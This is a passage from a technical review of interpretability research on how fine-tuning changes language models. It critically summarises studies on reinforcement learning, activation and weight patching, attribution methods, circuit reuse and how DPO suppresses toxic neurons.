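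Even the counting experiment includes a counterexample to the strongest version of this view, that fine-tuning only hides or reveals existing abilities. When none of the fine-tuning strings allowed the shortcut, fine-tuning at the medium learning rate raised accuracy at counting b from 27.1% to 99.8%. The ability wasn't wholly new, since the model had some practice with b and could already count a. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) also proves that, in a simplified setting, fine-tuning can learn a feature absent from pre-training while keeping the old features intact.

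Most of the current dispute is about reinforcement learning. A common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved results when k was small, but the base model often caught up when k was large. This suggests that training mainly made the model more likely to give solutions it could already produce.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) studied a model whose pre-training they controlled completely. They pre-trained it to rewrite strings one rule at a time, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a string to the correct single symbol. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pre-trained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning,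 it could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts.

Because the rules were known, the researchers could check every step. The model had begun to combine rules, replacing "bae" directly with "a", although the pre-training examples contained only single-rule steps. Training the model only on its own successful attempts also produced shortcuts, but many more of them were invalid. That method trains the model to copy every step of a successful attempt, including mistakes that didn't affect the outcome. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, so it discourages steps that appear more often in failed attempts than in successful ones.

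The result carried over to Qwen3-4B, which learned to simplify logical circuits. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved problems in the four harder groups, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterward, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 in those groups. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required.

The ability is "new" only in a limited sense, however. The problems were hard because a solution using one rule at a time would exceed the limit on answer length, and the base model might have solved some of them with more space. Reinforcement learning added a shorter procedure made from known rules. These shortcuts also depended on pre-training, and did not develop reliably when the pre-training data contained enough reductions but seldom several in a row.

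In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the two sides describe different starting points. The experiments use two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, so 52741 becomes 27415, and G adds 3 to the first digit, so 27415 becomes 57415. Each test problem requires two to four operations, including both F and G. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B on 150 new problems, before and after the same reinforcement learning.

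| Earlier supervised training | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed problems | 0.3% | 17.2% | 3.3% | 37.6% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed problems | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed problems | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

Knowing both operations wasn't enough for a model to learn, because if every attempt fails, all the rewards are the same and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Gemma-3-1B, trained on F and G separately, also scored zero on the test problems before reinforcement learning, but it rose to 47.6% at pass@1. It had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for it to begin learning.

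In the last row, most of the gain is in pass@1, as expected if training makes existing solutions more likely. In the row above, pass@64 also rises sharply, so training has enabled the model to solve many more problems within 64 attempts. Training can therefore have either effect in the same model, depending on what the model could do before.

Qu acknowledges that measuring the separate skills hasn't yet been shown to improve predictions beyond measuring how often the model already finds a full solution. One reason is that a model can fail a test of a single skill it has. After training on F and 300 mixed problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored zero when tested on G alone, but used G correctly in some full solutions.

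## Swapping activations and tracing circuits across two models

To find out which components of an ordinary language model a behaviour depends on, researchers usually use activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

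1. Choose a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save the output of one component, such as the feed-forward network in one layer.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but replace that component's output with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the model's scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat this for every component of interest.

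The choice of prompts limits what the experiment can find. Both prompts here are English sentences about a landmark's location, so patching between them won't reveal the components that recognise English. Patching between the Colosseum prompt and its Italian translation would reveal them.

Patching also works in two directions. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on the activation it replaces.

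### What a restored behaviour proves

If patching an activation restores a behaviour, that activation was enough to produce the behaviour while the rest of the model processed the other prompt. But the patched component may only have passed on the results of earlier computation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit (a set of components and connections that together carry out a task) that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the score of "Prize" in response to the combination.

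Suppose a researcher runs the model on two random words and patches in activations from "Nobel Peace". Patching the neuron makes the model predict "Prize", because the neuron's saved activation already includes the head's contribution. Patching only the head has no effect, because the word "Peace" is still missing. If the researcher instead starts from "Nobel Peace", disrupting either the head or the neuron stops the model from predicting "Prize".

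A patch with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is irrelevant. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, gives a simpler rule that an unchanged output means the information was elsewhere. That rule would wrongly exclude the head. The reverse test can also miss a head that matters, because some models have backup heads that take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

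Patching one component at a time can also miss effects that appear only when two components change together. Suppose the output is a polynomial in two activations, a and b, with terms up to the third degree. Three of the ten possible terms (ab, a²b and ab²) involve both activations, so they never affect the output if one activation always stays at a baseline of zero. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates that, for components with simple linear links between them, this kind of patching can't detect 30% of the possible terms with two components and 71% with five.

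### Patching from one model to another

Researchers can study fine-tuning by giving the base and fine-tuned models the same prompt and copying activations between them in either direction. Late components are still a problem, because their activations also reflect changes to earlier weights. In the two-step model at the start, patching the activation after step 2 reproduced the fine-tuned output, although fine-tuning had changed only the weight in step 1.

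In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) used this approach to study which tokens carry a fine-tuned behaviour. A transformer stores the key and value vectors of the tokens it has already processed to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Loos and Eberle had one model read the prompt and the other write the answer from the stored vectors. In some runs, the first model also supplied the vectors for the answer so far. They tested 12 LoRA fine-tunes of each of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

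| Fine-tuned behaviour | Fine-tuned model reads, base model writes | Base model reads, fine-tuned model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions, such as always answering in German | Mostly appears | Mostly disappears |
| Dispositions, such as giving harmful advice | Appears to a substantial degree | Mostly disappears |
| Skills, such as extracting data into a set format | Mostly absent | Mostly remains |

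After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, whereas the base model never did. When the base model generated answers using the fine-tuned model's stored vectors for both the prompt and the answer, the rate was 4.8%.

Much of the effect came from a few positions, particularly in the system prompt and the markers between turns of the chat. These tokens were identical in every training example, so fine-tuning may have taught the model to store the behaviour there. But models trained with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning relied less on their own stored vectors.

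### Estimating the effect of every connection

Patching takes far more compute when researchers test connections as well as components. Researchers call the components nodes and the connections edges, where each edge carries one component's output to a later component's input. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports that even GPT-2 Small has on the order of 10,000 edges, each of which needs its own run.

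Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced a much faster estimate called edge attribution patching (EAP). It uses a clean prompt and a corrupted one with the crucial information changed. If e is the activation along an edge and L is a measure of performance, such as the right answer's score minus a wrong answer's, then

change in L ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e,

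with the gradient taken at e_clean. This is a first-order approximation, which treats L as a straight line. Two forward passes provide the activations and one backward pass provides every gradient, so the method can score all the edges at once. The researcher then ranks the edges by the absolute size of their scores and keeps the highest.

The estimate can be poor when L curves. Suppose L = √e and corruption changes e from 1 to 9. L actually changes by 3 − 1 = 2, but its slope at e = 1 is 0.5, so EAP predicts 0.5 × 8 = 4. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores were typically about twice the true patching effects and explained only 27% of their variation. Still, across three tasks, EAP was better on average than a slower method based on real patching at recovering circuits that people had already worked out. EAP is therefore more useful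 for finding candidate edges than for measuring their effects.

A later version, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the slope at several points between the clean and corrupted values. In the example, the average slope over the whole range is 0.25, which gives the correct answer of 2. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) scored how well the circuits found by each method reproduced a model's behaviour. EAP's score fell from 0.958 in a base Llama model to 0.840 in its instruction-tuned version, while EAP-IG's score stayed above 0.91 in every tuned model. So if EAP finds different circuits before and after tuning, part of the difference may come from the method.

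### Circuits that survive fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fine-tuned models use the same circuit as their base model to remember which object is in which of seven boxes. After "The apple is in Box F" and six similar statements, the model had to complete "Box F contains the" with "apple". The paper compared Llama-7B with its fine-tuned versions Vicuna, Goat and FLoat. Goat and FLoat were trained on the same arithmetic problems, Goat with LoRA and FLoat with full fine-tuning.

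The researchers used path patching, which tests the effect of one component on another, to find 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that carry out the task. Some heads locate the right object in the prompt, others pass its position to the last token, and a final group uses that position to fetch the object. The researchers tested the same 72 heads in all four models by replacing the output of each remaining head with its average value.

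| Model | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored at most 1%, so the fine-tuned models still use these heads. But the old circuit is less complete than it looks in the final column, because most of the 82% was already there before fine-tuning. The 72 heads account for only seven points of Goat's 16-point improvement. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all the original ones. The added heads did the same kinds of work as the old ones.

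The test also left every feed-forward network in place, with its fine-tuned weights, so some of the improvement that seems to come from the 72 heads may come from those networks.

To find which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues patched groups of heads from Goat and FLoat into Llama-7B. Patching the heads that fetch the object raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, and patching the heads that pass on the position also raised it substantially. They conclude that fine-tuning improved both steps. However, the fetching heads come last, so their outputs include any improvement in the earlier steps. Patching them shows that the base model can use the improved signal, but not that fine-tuning changed the fetching heads themselves.

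In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that this kind of study starts with models that are already fairly good at the task. They chose five types of mathematics problem on which Pythia-1.4B scored 16% to 40% before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA and used EAP-IG to find a circuit at each of several checkpoints, keeping the top 5% of edges.

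The nodes stayed largely the same while the edges changed. On three of the tasks, edges changed between checkpoints at two to three times the rate of nodes. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, and most edge changes were in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly reorganises the connections between existing components.

Part of this difference may come from the counting method. A node can stay in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so the circuit can gain and lose edges without losing any nodes. An edge with a score near the 5% cut-off can also enter and leave repeatedly, and each move counts as a change.

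The edge changes seem useful for deciding which layers to give more capacity in training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model again, giving higher-rank LoRA matrices to the five layers whose edges had changed most. Accuracy was 0.5 to 10.5 percentage points higher than when they gave the extra capacity to five random layers. But they had to complete one fine-tune before they could choose those layers.

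### The same heads in base and instruction-tuned models

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka et al., 2026) tested whether instruction tuning reuses circuits too. It compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B on prompts that contradict facts the models learned in training, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." The model then had to complete a second sentence about Messi's sport. Some attention heads promote the answer in the prompt, and others promote the learned answer.

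Tuning reduced the share of prompts on which the models repeated the false answer from 65–87% to 22–37%. But when the same claim appeared in a longer, more convincing passage, the tuned models accepted it 88–99% of the time.

To compare circuits, Pandere and colleagues listed the ten most important heads of each kind in each model. They measured overlap as the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of ten that share eight heads score 8/12, or 0.67. The average overlap between base and tuned models was 0.60 in Qwen, 0.74 in Llama and 0.82 in Gemma, far above chance. They had decided beforehand to count anything above 0.6 as high, so Qwen only just qualified.

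The overlap between the top 50 edges was lower, at 0.39 to 0.61, and it depended on how many edges the researchers included:

| Model family | Top 10 edges | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Gemma | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

All three families appear to keep the same connections after fine-tuning when the circuit includes only ten edges, but none clearly does when it includes 1,000. Any claim that fine-tuning preserves or rewires a circuit therefore needs to specify how many edges were included.

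The evidence for the heads is stronger because it includes an intervention. Replacing the outputs of the top five prompt-favouring heads with their averages reduced the rate of accepting false answers by 31 to 83 percentage points in the base models and by 10 to 34 points in the tuned models, which accepted fewer to begin with. Doing the same to random heads in the upper layers had almost no effect on average.

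Pandere and colleagues describe tuning as "gating", meaning that it adjusts how strongly the same late heads act rather than building a new circuit. They found that the same heads matter before and after tuning, but tuning may have altered the heads' input by changing an earlier layer, rather than changing the heads themselves. Patching activations between the base and tuned models could help separate these explanations, but the researchers leave that for future work. They also gave the tuned models plain text without the usual chat format, so the heads might behave differently in a conversation.

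### Preference tuning and toxic text

DPO can change behaviour while hardly moving the weights, as the leverage measurements showed. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined how this works in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. They trained it to prefer harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences over toxic ones. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

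Before DPO training, the researchers looked for feed-forward neurons that promote toxic language. They trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments, then selected the 128 neurons whose output vectors were most closely aligned with the probe's direction. Many of these vectors raised the probability of insults and swear words. DPO barely changed them, and every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version.

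The toxic neurons fired less strongly because small weight changes across many earlier layers shifted the residual stream away from the directions that activate them. Much of this shift came from neurons that were almost inactive. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron's activation is often slightly below zero. If the activation is −0.05 and training moves the neuron's output vector by −0.2 in some direction, the neuron's contribution in that direction rises by 0.01. Thousands of these negligible changes can add up to a shift in the residual stream.

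Lee and colleagues then multiplied the input weights of just seven toxic neurons by ten, so that they fired more strongly. Toxicity returned to 0.458, while the model's ability to predict ordinary text stayed about the same. This is good evidence that DPO left the mechanism for producing toxic text in place.

Amplifying a neuron can produce toxic text whatever DPO did, so this result is weaker evidence that DPO worked mainly by lowering those neurons' activations. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested this more directly by patching the neurons' post-DPO activations into the original models. Patching 256 toxic neurons reduced toxicity by only 2.5% to 24% as much as full DPO did, depending on the model, so most of the effect must involve other neurons.

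The diffuse change contrasts with the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found in a few neurons of their small models. Lee and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the difference may arise because DPO limits drift from the reference model, which discourages large local changes. Mukherjee and colleagues later found that removing such a limit hardly affected the share of weights that changed, but this doesn't show whether the limit affects how the changes spread across layers.

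Other kinds of preference tuning may work differently. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six algorithms in three model architectures. DPO often made it harder for a linear probe to separate preferred from rejected responses, while two other algorithms tended to make it easier. The effects also varied by architecture.

### A mid-layer effect in one small model

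Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, concluded that the effects of tuning were much more localized, after patching activations between Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. Using 80 pairs of responses from a human preference dataset, Chaudhury copied the tuned model's activations into the base model one layer at a time and measured how much the log probability of the preferred response rose relative to the rejected one. The largest effects came from the middle of the 16 layers.

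Chaudhury then predicted the patching effect from how far each layer's activations had moved, using LASSO regression, which sets the coefficients of less useful predictors to zero. Only layer 8 kept a non-zero coefficient, −0.18. This is the main support for describing alignment as a bottleneck in a single layer, but it is doubtful because activation changes in neighbouring layers tend to be closely correlated, and LASSO often keeps just one of several correlated predictors. The negative coefficient also means that larger changes in layer 8 predicted smaller gains, which is hard to reconcile with this layer's change producing the alignment.

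The patching result is more direct, but a mid-layer activation includes everything that earlier layers have contributed. The result also comes from one small model and 80 examples. It can't be attributed specifically to preference tuning, because Chaudhury describes the tuned model as supervised fine-tuned in one place and labels it DPO in another. The study is a reason to test the middle layers of larger models, but it is too limited to predict the same result there.

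### Whether the layers that change most matter most

Li and colleagues tested directly whether the amount of change in a layer indicates its importance. They fine-tuned each of their four models on six datasets, two each for sentiment classification, question answering and English–French translation. For each fine-tuned model, they compared the layers that had changed with the layers the task relied on.

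Besides computing the similarity scores that showed a late-layer change, they measured how much the distribution of each head's attention had changed. They also used the model's output layer to convert each layer's activations into words, to see how early the right answer appeared. Fine-tuning improved these readings mostly in the later layers. This is partly expected, because the output layer is designed to read the final activations and may miss information that earlier layers store in another form.

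Li and colleagues measured importance by running EAP on the fine-tuned models. They corrupted the prompts by masking the words that conveyed sentiment, the answer in a question's passage, or the whole sentence to be translated. They kept the 400 highest-scoring edges and added up the scores in each layer.

They summarised how evenly importance was spread using normalised entropy. If pₗ is layer l's share of the total score and the model has N layers, then

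entropy = −(sum of pₗ log pₗ) / log N.

The result is 1 if every layer has an equal share and 0 if one layer has everything. It ranged from 0.40 to 0.74 for importance and was consistently higher for attention change. In a 16-layer model such as Llama-3.2-1B, 0.40 is equivalent to an even spread over about three layers, and 0.74 to an even spread over about eight. Li and colleagues call the important components "highly localised", which fits 0.40 much better than 0.74.

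The comparison is also biased towards that conclusion. The importance scores include only the top 400 edges and count the rest as zero, which makes importance look more concentrated, whereas the attention measure includes every head.

The layers where attention changed the most were often not the ones with the highest EAP scores. Li and colleagues conclude that the amount of change is "only weakly correlated with causal relevance". The mismatch appears across several models and tasks, but they base their conclusion on plots of individual layers and don't report a correlation coefficient, so its strength is unknown.

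Because EAP is an approximation, they checked the selected edges in two ways. Keeping only the top 400 edges and setting the rest to zero preserved at least 90% of performance. Replacing the signals on those 400 edges with signals from the corrupted prompt reduced performance by 79% to 86%. Doing the same to 400 random edges reduced it by 44% to 67%.

EAP clearly did better than chance. But if 400 edges are nearly sufficient, it is surprising that disrupting a random 400 does so much damage. The type of intervention may explain this, since a signal from a corrupted prompt can introduce wrong information into later layers, while a zero only removes information. The task may also depend on more edges than the first check suggests.

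### Interference between tasks

Li and colleagues also used the circuits to study why learning one task can harm another. For 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, they fine-tuned a model on the first task and measured how much its performance on the second declined. The decline tended to be larger when the two tasks shared more of their top 400 components. The correlation was positive in all four models and was 0.5 in GPT-2 Small.

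Shared components don't always cause harm. In Llama-3.2-1B, two sentiment datasets had an overlap of about 40%, and training on either one improved performance on the other. The results for dissimilar tasks also depend heavily on which task the model learned first:

| Llama-3.2-1B, first task | Average overlap with dissimilar tasks | Decline on the second task |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classification | 29% | 53–99% |
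| Question answering or translation | 28% | 2–29% |

The average overlap is almost the same in both rows, so it can't explain the large difference in damage. Training a model to give short sentiment labels may make it worse at writing longer answers. The 24 pairs also come from only six fine-tunes per model, so they aren't fully independent.

Li and colleagues tested whether the shared components caused the interference by freezing them and training the rest of the model on the first task. In all nine combinations they tried, performance on the second task was 2% to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. These combinations covered only two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B.

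This intervention is stronger evidence than the correlation, but Li and colleagues don't compare it with freezing an equal number of random components. That control is important because freezing any large group of components limits how far fine-tuning can change a model, and that alone may protect its other abilities. Li and colleagues also don't report how well the models learned the first task under this restriction, so the protection may have come at the expense of learning.

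They acknowledge that their study covers only three kinds of task and models of up to 7 billion parameters. They ran EAP on the fine-tuned models, so a high score shows that a component helps with the task after fine-tuning. The component may have been just as important before, and may hardly have changed. Their results give good reason not to use the size of a layer's change to measure its importance to the task, but don't identify which components produced the improvement.

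## Transplanting fine-tuned weights into the base model

Activation patching can't isolate the components that fine-tuning improved, because an activation in a late layer also reflects changes in earlier layers. Researchers can avoid this problem by copying weights between models. In Prakash and colleagues' experiment with objects in boxes, for example, copying only the heads' weights would have left Llama's earlier layers unchanged, so any gain would have come from the heads.

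Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, point out that transplanting a component's fine-tuned weights leaves its incoming residual stream unchanged and changes only how the component processes it.

### Grafting a few thousand weights

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, developed an early version called grafting. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on 13 classification tasks. For each task, they looked for a very small set of weights that would carry the new skill back into the original model:

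grafted weight = γ × fine-tuned weight + (1 − γ) × original weight,

where γ is 1 for weights in the set and 0 for all others.

There are too many possible sets of weights to try them all, so the researchers let γ take values between 0 and 1 during the search and adjusted it by gradient descent. They started with the roughly one in 100,000 weights that had changed most, then added or dropped weights over 100 steps to reduce errors on the task. They used the search only to choose which weights to copy, not to change their values.

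The final sets contained fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the model. With 4,096 training examples per class, the grafted models kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task.

| Task | Fine-tuned accuracy | Grafted accuracy | Same answer as the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 92.3% | 92.4% | 95.3% |
| Topic of news stories | 92.7% | 91.1% | 95.1% |
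| Whether a sentence answers a question | 88.0% | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| MNLI | 81.8% | 78.0% | 86.4% |

The 95% figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes accuracy that a model could get by guessing. In the third row, guessing would score about 50%, so the graft recovered 34.7 of the 38 points above chance, or 91%.

Most of the fine-tuned model's overconfidence depended on weight changes left out of the graft. On the same task, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 10.2 points after fine-tuning but 1.0 in the grafted model.

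Copying the weights that had changed most, without the search, worked much worse for sets this small. The search mostly selected weights in the middle layers, except for news topics. It favoured attention value matrices, the first feed-forward matrix and the rescaling parameters.

The small size of these sets also depends on how the model was trained. Panigrahi and colleagues found small sets after training with plain stochastic gradient descent. After training on a single task with AdamW, they found small sets that worked well only if they had penalised the total movement of the weights. But a model trained with AdamW on eight tasks at once had small sets even without the penalty. In multi-task models, the sets for different tasks barely overlapped, and each helped mainly with its own task and similar ones.

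Grafting shows that a set of weights is enough for a task, but not that the fine-tuned model relies only on that set, because another set might work just as well. The search also uses the task's labels to choose among millions of weights, which is a kind of training.

### How weight patching scores a component

Sun and colleagues applied the idea to single attention heads and feed-forward neurons in models that write text. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. For a neuron, they copied all its weights. In Llama, these are two sets of input weights, called "gate" and "up", and one set of output weights. For a head, they copied only the query and output weights, because in the two newer models several heads share the same key and value weights.

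They considered generated text too unstable a measure for ranking individual components, so they built an internal yardstick for each instruction:

1. Run the tuned model on prompts with the instruction, such as "answer in capital letters", and on the same prompts without it.
2. At each layer, average the difference between the two residual streams at a chosen token. The result is a steering direction, v.
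3. Add each layer's direction to the base model's activations and measure how well the model then follows the instruction.
4. Keep the direction from the layer where this works best, called the anchor layer.

The default anchor layers were 17 of 28 in the smallest model, 20 of 32 in the next and 27 of 40 in the largest. Adding the direction brought the base models close to the tuned models' accuracy, and occasionally slightly above it.

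Let F(M, x) be the similarity between v and model M's activation at the anchor layer on prompt x. The gap between the two models is

G(x) = F(tuned, x) − F(base, x).

The restoration score for a component c is the share of this gap that its tuned weights close when copied alone into the base model:

E_w(c) = average over x of [F(base with c's tuned weights, x) − F(base, x)] / G(x).

The subscript w stands for "weights". A score of 0 means copying the component doesn't change the similarity, a score of 1 means it closes the whole gap, and a negative score means it moves the base model further from the tuned one.

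Computing this exactly takes a separate test for every component. Sun and colleagues therefore also used an estimate called first-order weight attribution:

E_w(c) ≈ average over x of [sum over c's weights of Δθₚ × ∂F/∂θₚ] / G(x).

Here Δθₚ is how much fine-tuning changed weight p, and ∂F/∂θₚ is how fast the base model's similarity to v rises as that weight increases. One backward pass gives the gradients for every component. The method resembles edge attribution patching, but uses weight changes instead of activation differences.

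In an invented example with one prompt and a three-weight neuron, the similarity is 0.20 in the base model and 0.70 in the tuned model, a gap of 0.50.

| Weight | Change in fine-tuning | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.030 |
| Up | −0.01 | −1.0 | 0.010 |
| Output | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.015 |

The products add up to 0.055, which gives an estimated score of 0.055 / 0.50 = 0.11. Suppose actually copying the three weights raises the similarity from 0.20 to 0.24. The exact score is then 0.04 / 0.50 = 0.08. The estimate is too high because it assumes the similarity keeps rising at its initial rate.

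A neuron with much larger weight changes would score zero if its gradients were zero, so the score is more informative about a particular behaviour than the size of ΔW.

### Sources, routers and executors

The main example was the instruction to write in English capitals. In all three models, weight patching identified mostly early neurons and activation patching mostly later components, with little overlap between the two.

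Sun and colleagues interpret this as a division of labour in which early neurons produce a signal representing the instruction, heads in the middle layers gather and route it, and late neurons turn it into text. For components after the anchor layer, they instead measured how close the base model's next-token probabilities came to the tuned model's.

They tested the account by disabling the highest-ranked 1% to 5% of heads or neurons in the tuned model and, separately, by copying those heads' or neurons' weights into the base model.

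| Components | Disabled in the tuned model | Copied into the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Heads before the anchor, from activation patching | Accuracy falls sharply | Little recovery |
| Neurons before the anchor, from weight patching | Accuracy falls sharply | Substantial recovery |
| Heads after the anchor | Accuracy falls for some heads | Little recovery |
| Neurons after the anchor | Accuracy falls sharply | Substantial recovery |

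The first row is what we would expect if these heads route a signal from elsewhere in the model. The tuned model needs them, but they can't create the signal in a base model that lacks its source.

In Llama-3.2-3B, however, copying a given percentage of the neurons transplants four times as many weights as copying the same percentage of the heads. Some of the neurons' advantage over the heads may therefore come from transplanting more of the tuned model.

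A fairer comparison is between components chosen by weight patching and those chosen by activation patching. Copying the top 5% of both heads and neurons into the base models recovered a large part of the tuned models' accuracy, and the sets chosen by weight patching consistently did better. This is the strongest result in favour of weight patching, because it measures whether the models' text followed the instruction.

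Other observations fit the proposed roles. The important heads attended much more to the instruction in the tuned model than in the base model. Late neurons tended to promote words or symbols related to the task, whereas the early neurons' effects on vocabulary were harder to interpret.

Sun and colleagues also traced the 20 highest-ranked heads from activation patching back to the neurons whose weight changes would help each head most. On average, 34% to 37% of these neurons were also on the weight-patching list, depending on the model. This is far above chance, but some overlap is expected because both lists come from multiplying the same weight changes by gradients derived from the same similarity score.

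### Accuracy and speed of the estimate

The estimate is much faster than exact weight patching, especially for neurons. The table compares the two methods on three consumer graphics cards. The last column shows how many of the top 20 heads or top 1,000 neurons they shared.

| Model and component | Exact | Estimate | Shared top components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, heads | 6 minutes | 4 seconds | 66% |
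| 8B, heads | 18 minutes | 5 seconds | 68% |
| 13B, heads | 52 minutes | 16 seconds | 66% |
| 3B, neurons | 25 hours | 6 seconds | 80% |
| 8B, neurons | 5.6 days | 5 seconds | 53% |
| 13B, neurons | 20 days | 28 seconds | 49% |

Finding half of the top 1,000 neurons among more than 500,000 is useful for choosing candidates. But the researchers ran exact neuron patching only on a limited set of cases, so most of the evidence about which neurons are sources comes from the estimate. The restoration tests partly make up for this because they copy the real weights.

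Sun and colleagues also used the scores to merge models specialized in instructions, code and mathematics, giving each model more influence over the components where it scored highest. This produced the best average result in three of four combinations. The merging result is weaker evidence about where the abilities are located, because merging evidently did more than preserve the instruction model's ability. One merged model scored 54.0% on IFEval, the instruction-following test, while the instruction model alone scored 35.5%.

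### Problems with the three-stage account

The evidence for this account comes from six IFEval tasks: using only capitals, avoiding commas, adding a title, dividing the answer into sections, highlighting sections and putting the answer in quotation marks. Sun and colleagues left out the other tasks because their steering directions were too weak. All six tasks concern the form of an answer. The results may not apply to behaviours that no single direction can produce, such as following a complicated argument.

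Ranking components by an internal measure can also be misleading, because a neuron might move the activation towards v without improving the text, or improve the text without affecting v. As a check, the researchers repeated the ranking for the capitals task in the 8B model using next-token probabilities instead, and found nearly the same components. This supports the ranking for that task, but they don't report the same check for the other five.

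Copying components one at a time, like activation patching, can miss joint effects. Suppose a model computes y = w₁ × w₂, and fine-tuning raises both weights from 1 to 3. The output rises from 1 to 9. Copying either weight alone raises it only to 3, which closes a quarter of the gap. The separate gains add up to half the gap, and the other half appears only when both weights change. Early neurons seem to work together like this, since disabling a few had little effect, but accuracy suddenly collapsed as more were disabled.

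Copying the late neurons into the base model restored a good deal of the behaviour, which is surprising if those neurons only respond to a signal from earlier layers and the base model lacks that signal. Perhaps the base model already produces a weak version of the signal, and the tuned neurons respond to it more strongly. Or the late neurons may contain part of the new behaviour themselves.

*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) shows that fine-tuned late layers can work largely independently of changes to earlier layers. The late layers of OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, still shifted the scores towards the answers it had learned when run on activations from the base model's earlier layers. The shift was more than three logits, enough to multiply the odds by about 20. The paper recommends testing late layers with both the base model's and the fine-tuned model's earlier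 layers. If they work only with the fine-tuned model's earlier layers, they depend on changes to those layers.

The six tasks also show little sign of sharing source neurons. The most important components differed from task to task. When Sun and colleagues copied the top 2,000 early neurons for one task, that task usually improved the most, with smaller effects on the others. A developer who found the source of one instruction would therefore still have to search for the source of another.

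Tests on Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models showed a similar contrast between heads and neurons on the capitals task. These tests didn't separate early components from late ones, so they don't establish the full sequence outside the Llama family.

### Swapping whole layers

Swapping whole blocks of layers locates the effects of fine-tuning less precisely, but it captures the joint effects of layers within a block and often changes the model's behaviour enough to measure. Different experiments find these effects at different depths.

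*Represented but misread* (2026) provides evidence that the change starts in the early layers. It combined layers from the base and supervised fine-tuned versions of Apertus, a 32-layer model, and tested the combined models' judgements using textbook summaries. It measured d′, which is zero when a model can't tell two kinds of case apart. The base model scored 0.43. Replacing its first eight layers with the fine-tuned ones lowered the score to −0.50, while replacing only the other 24 raised it to 0.59. The fine-tuned early layers were enough to remove the base model's ability to tell the cases apart.

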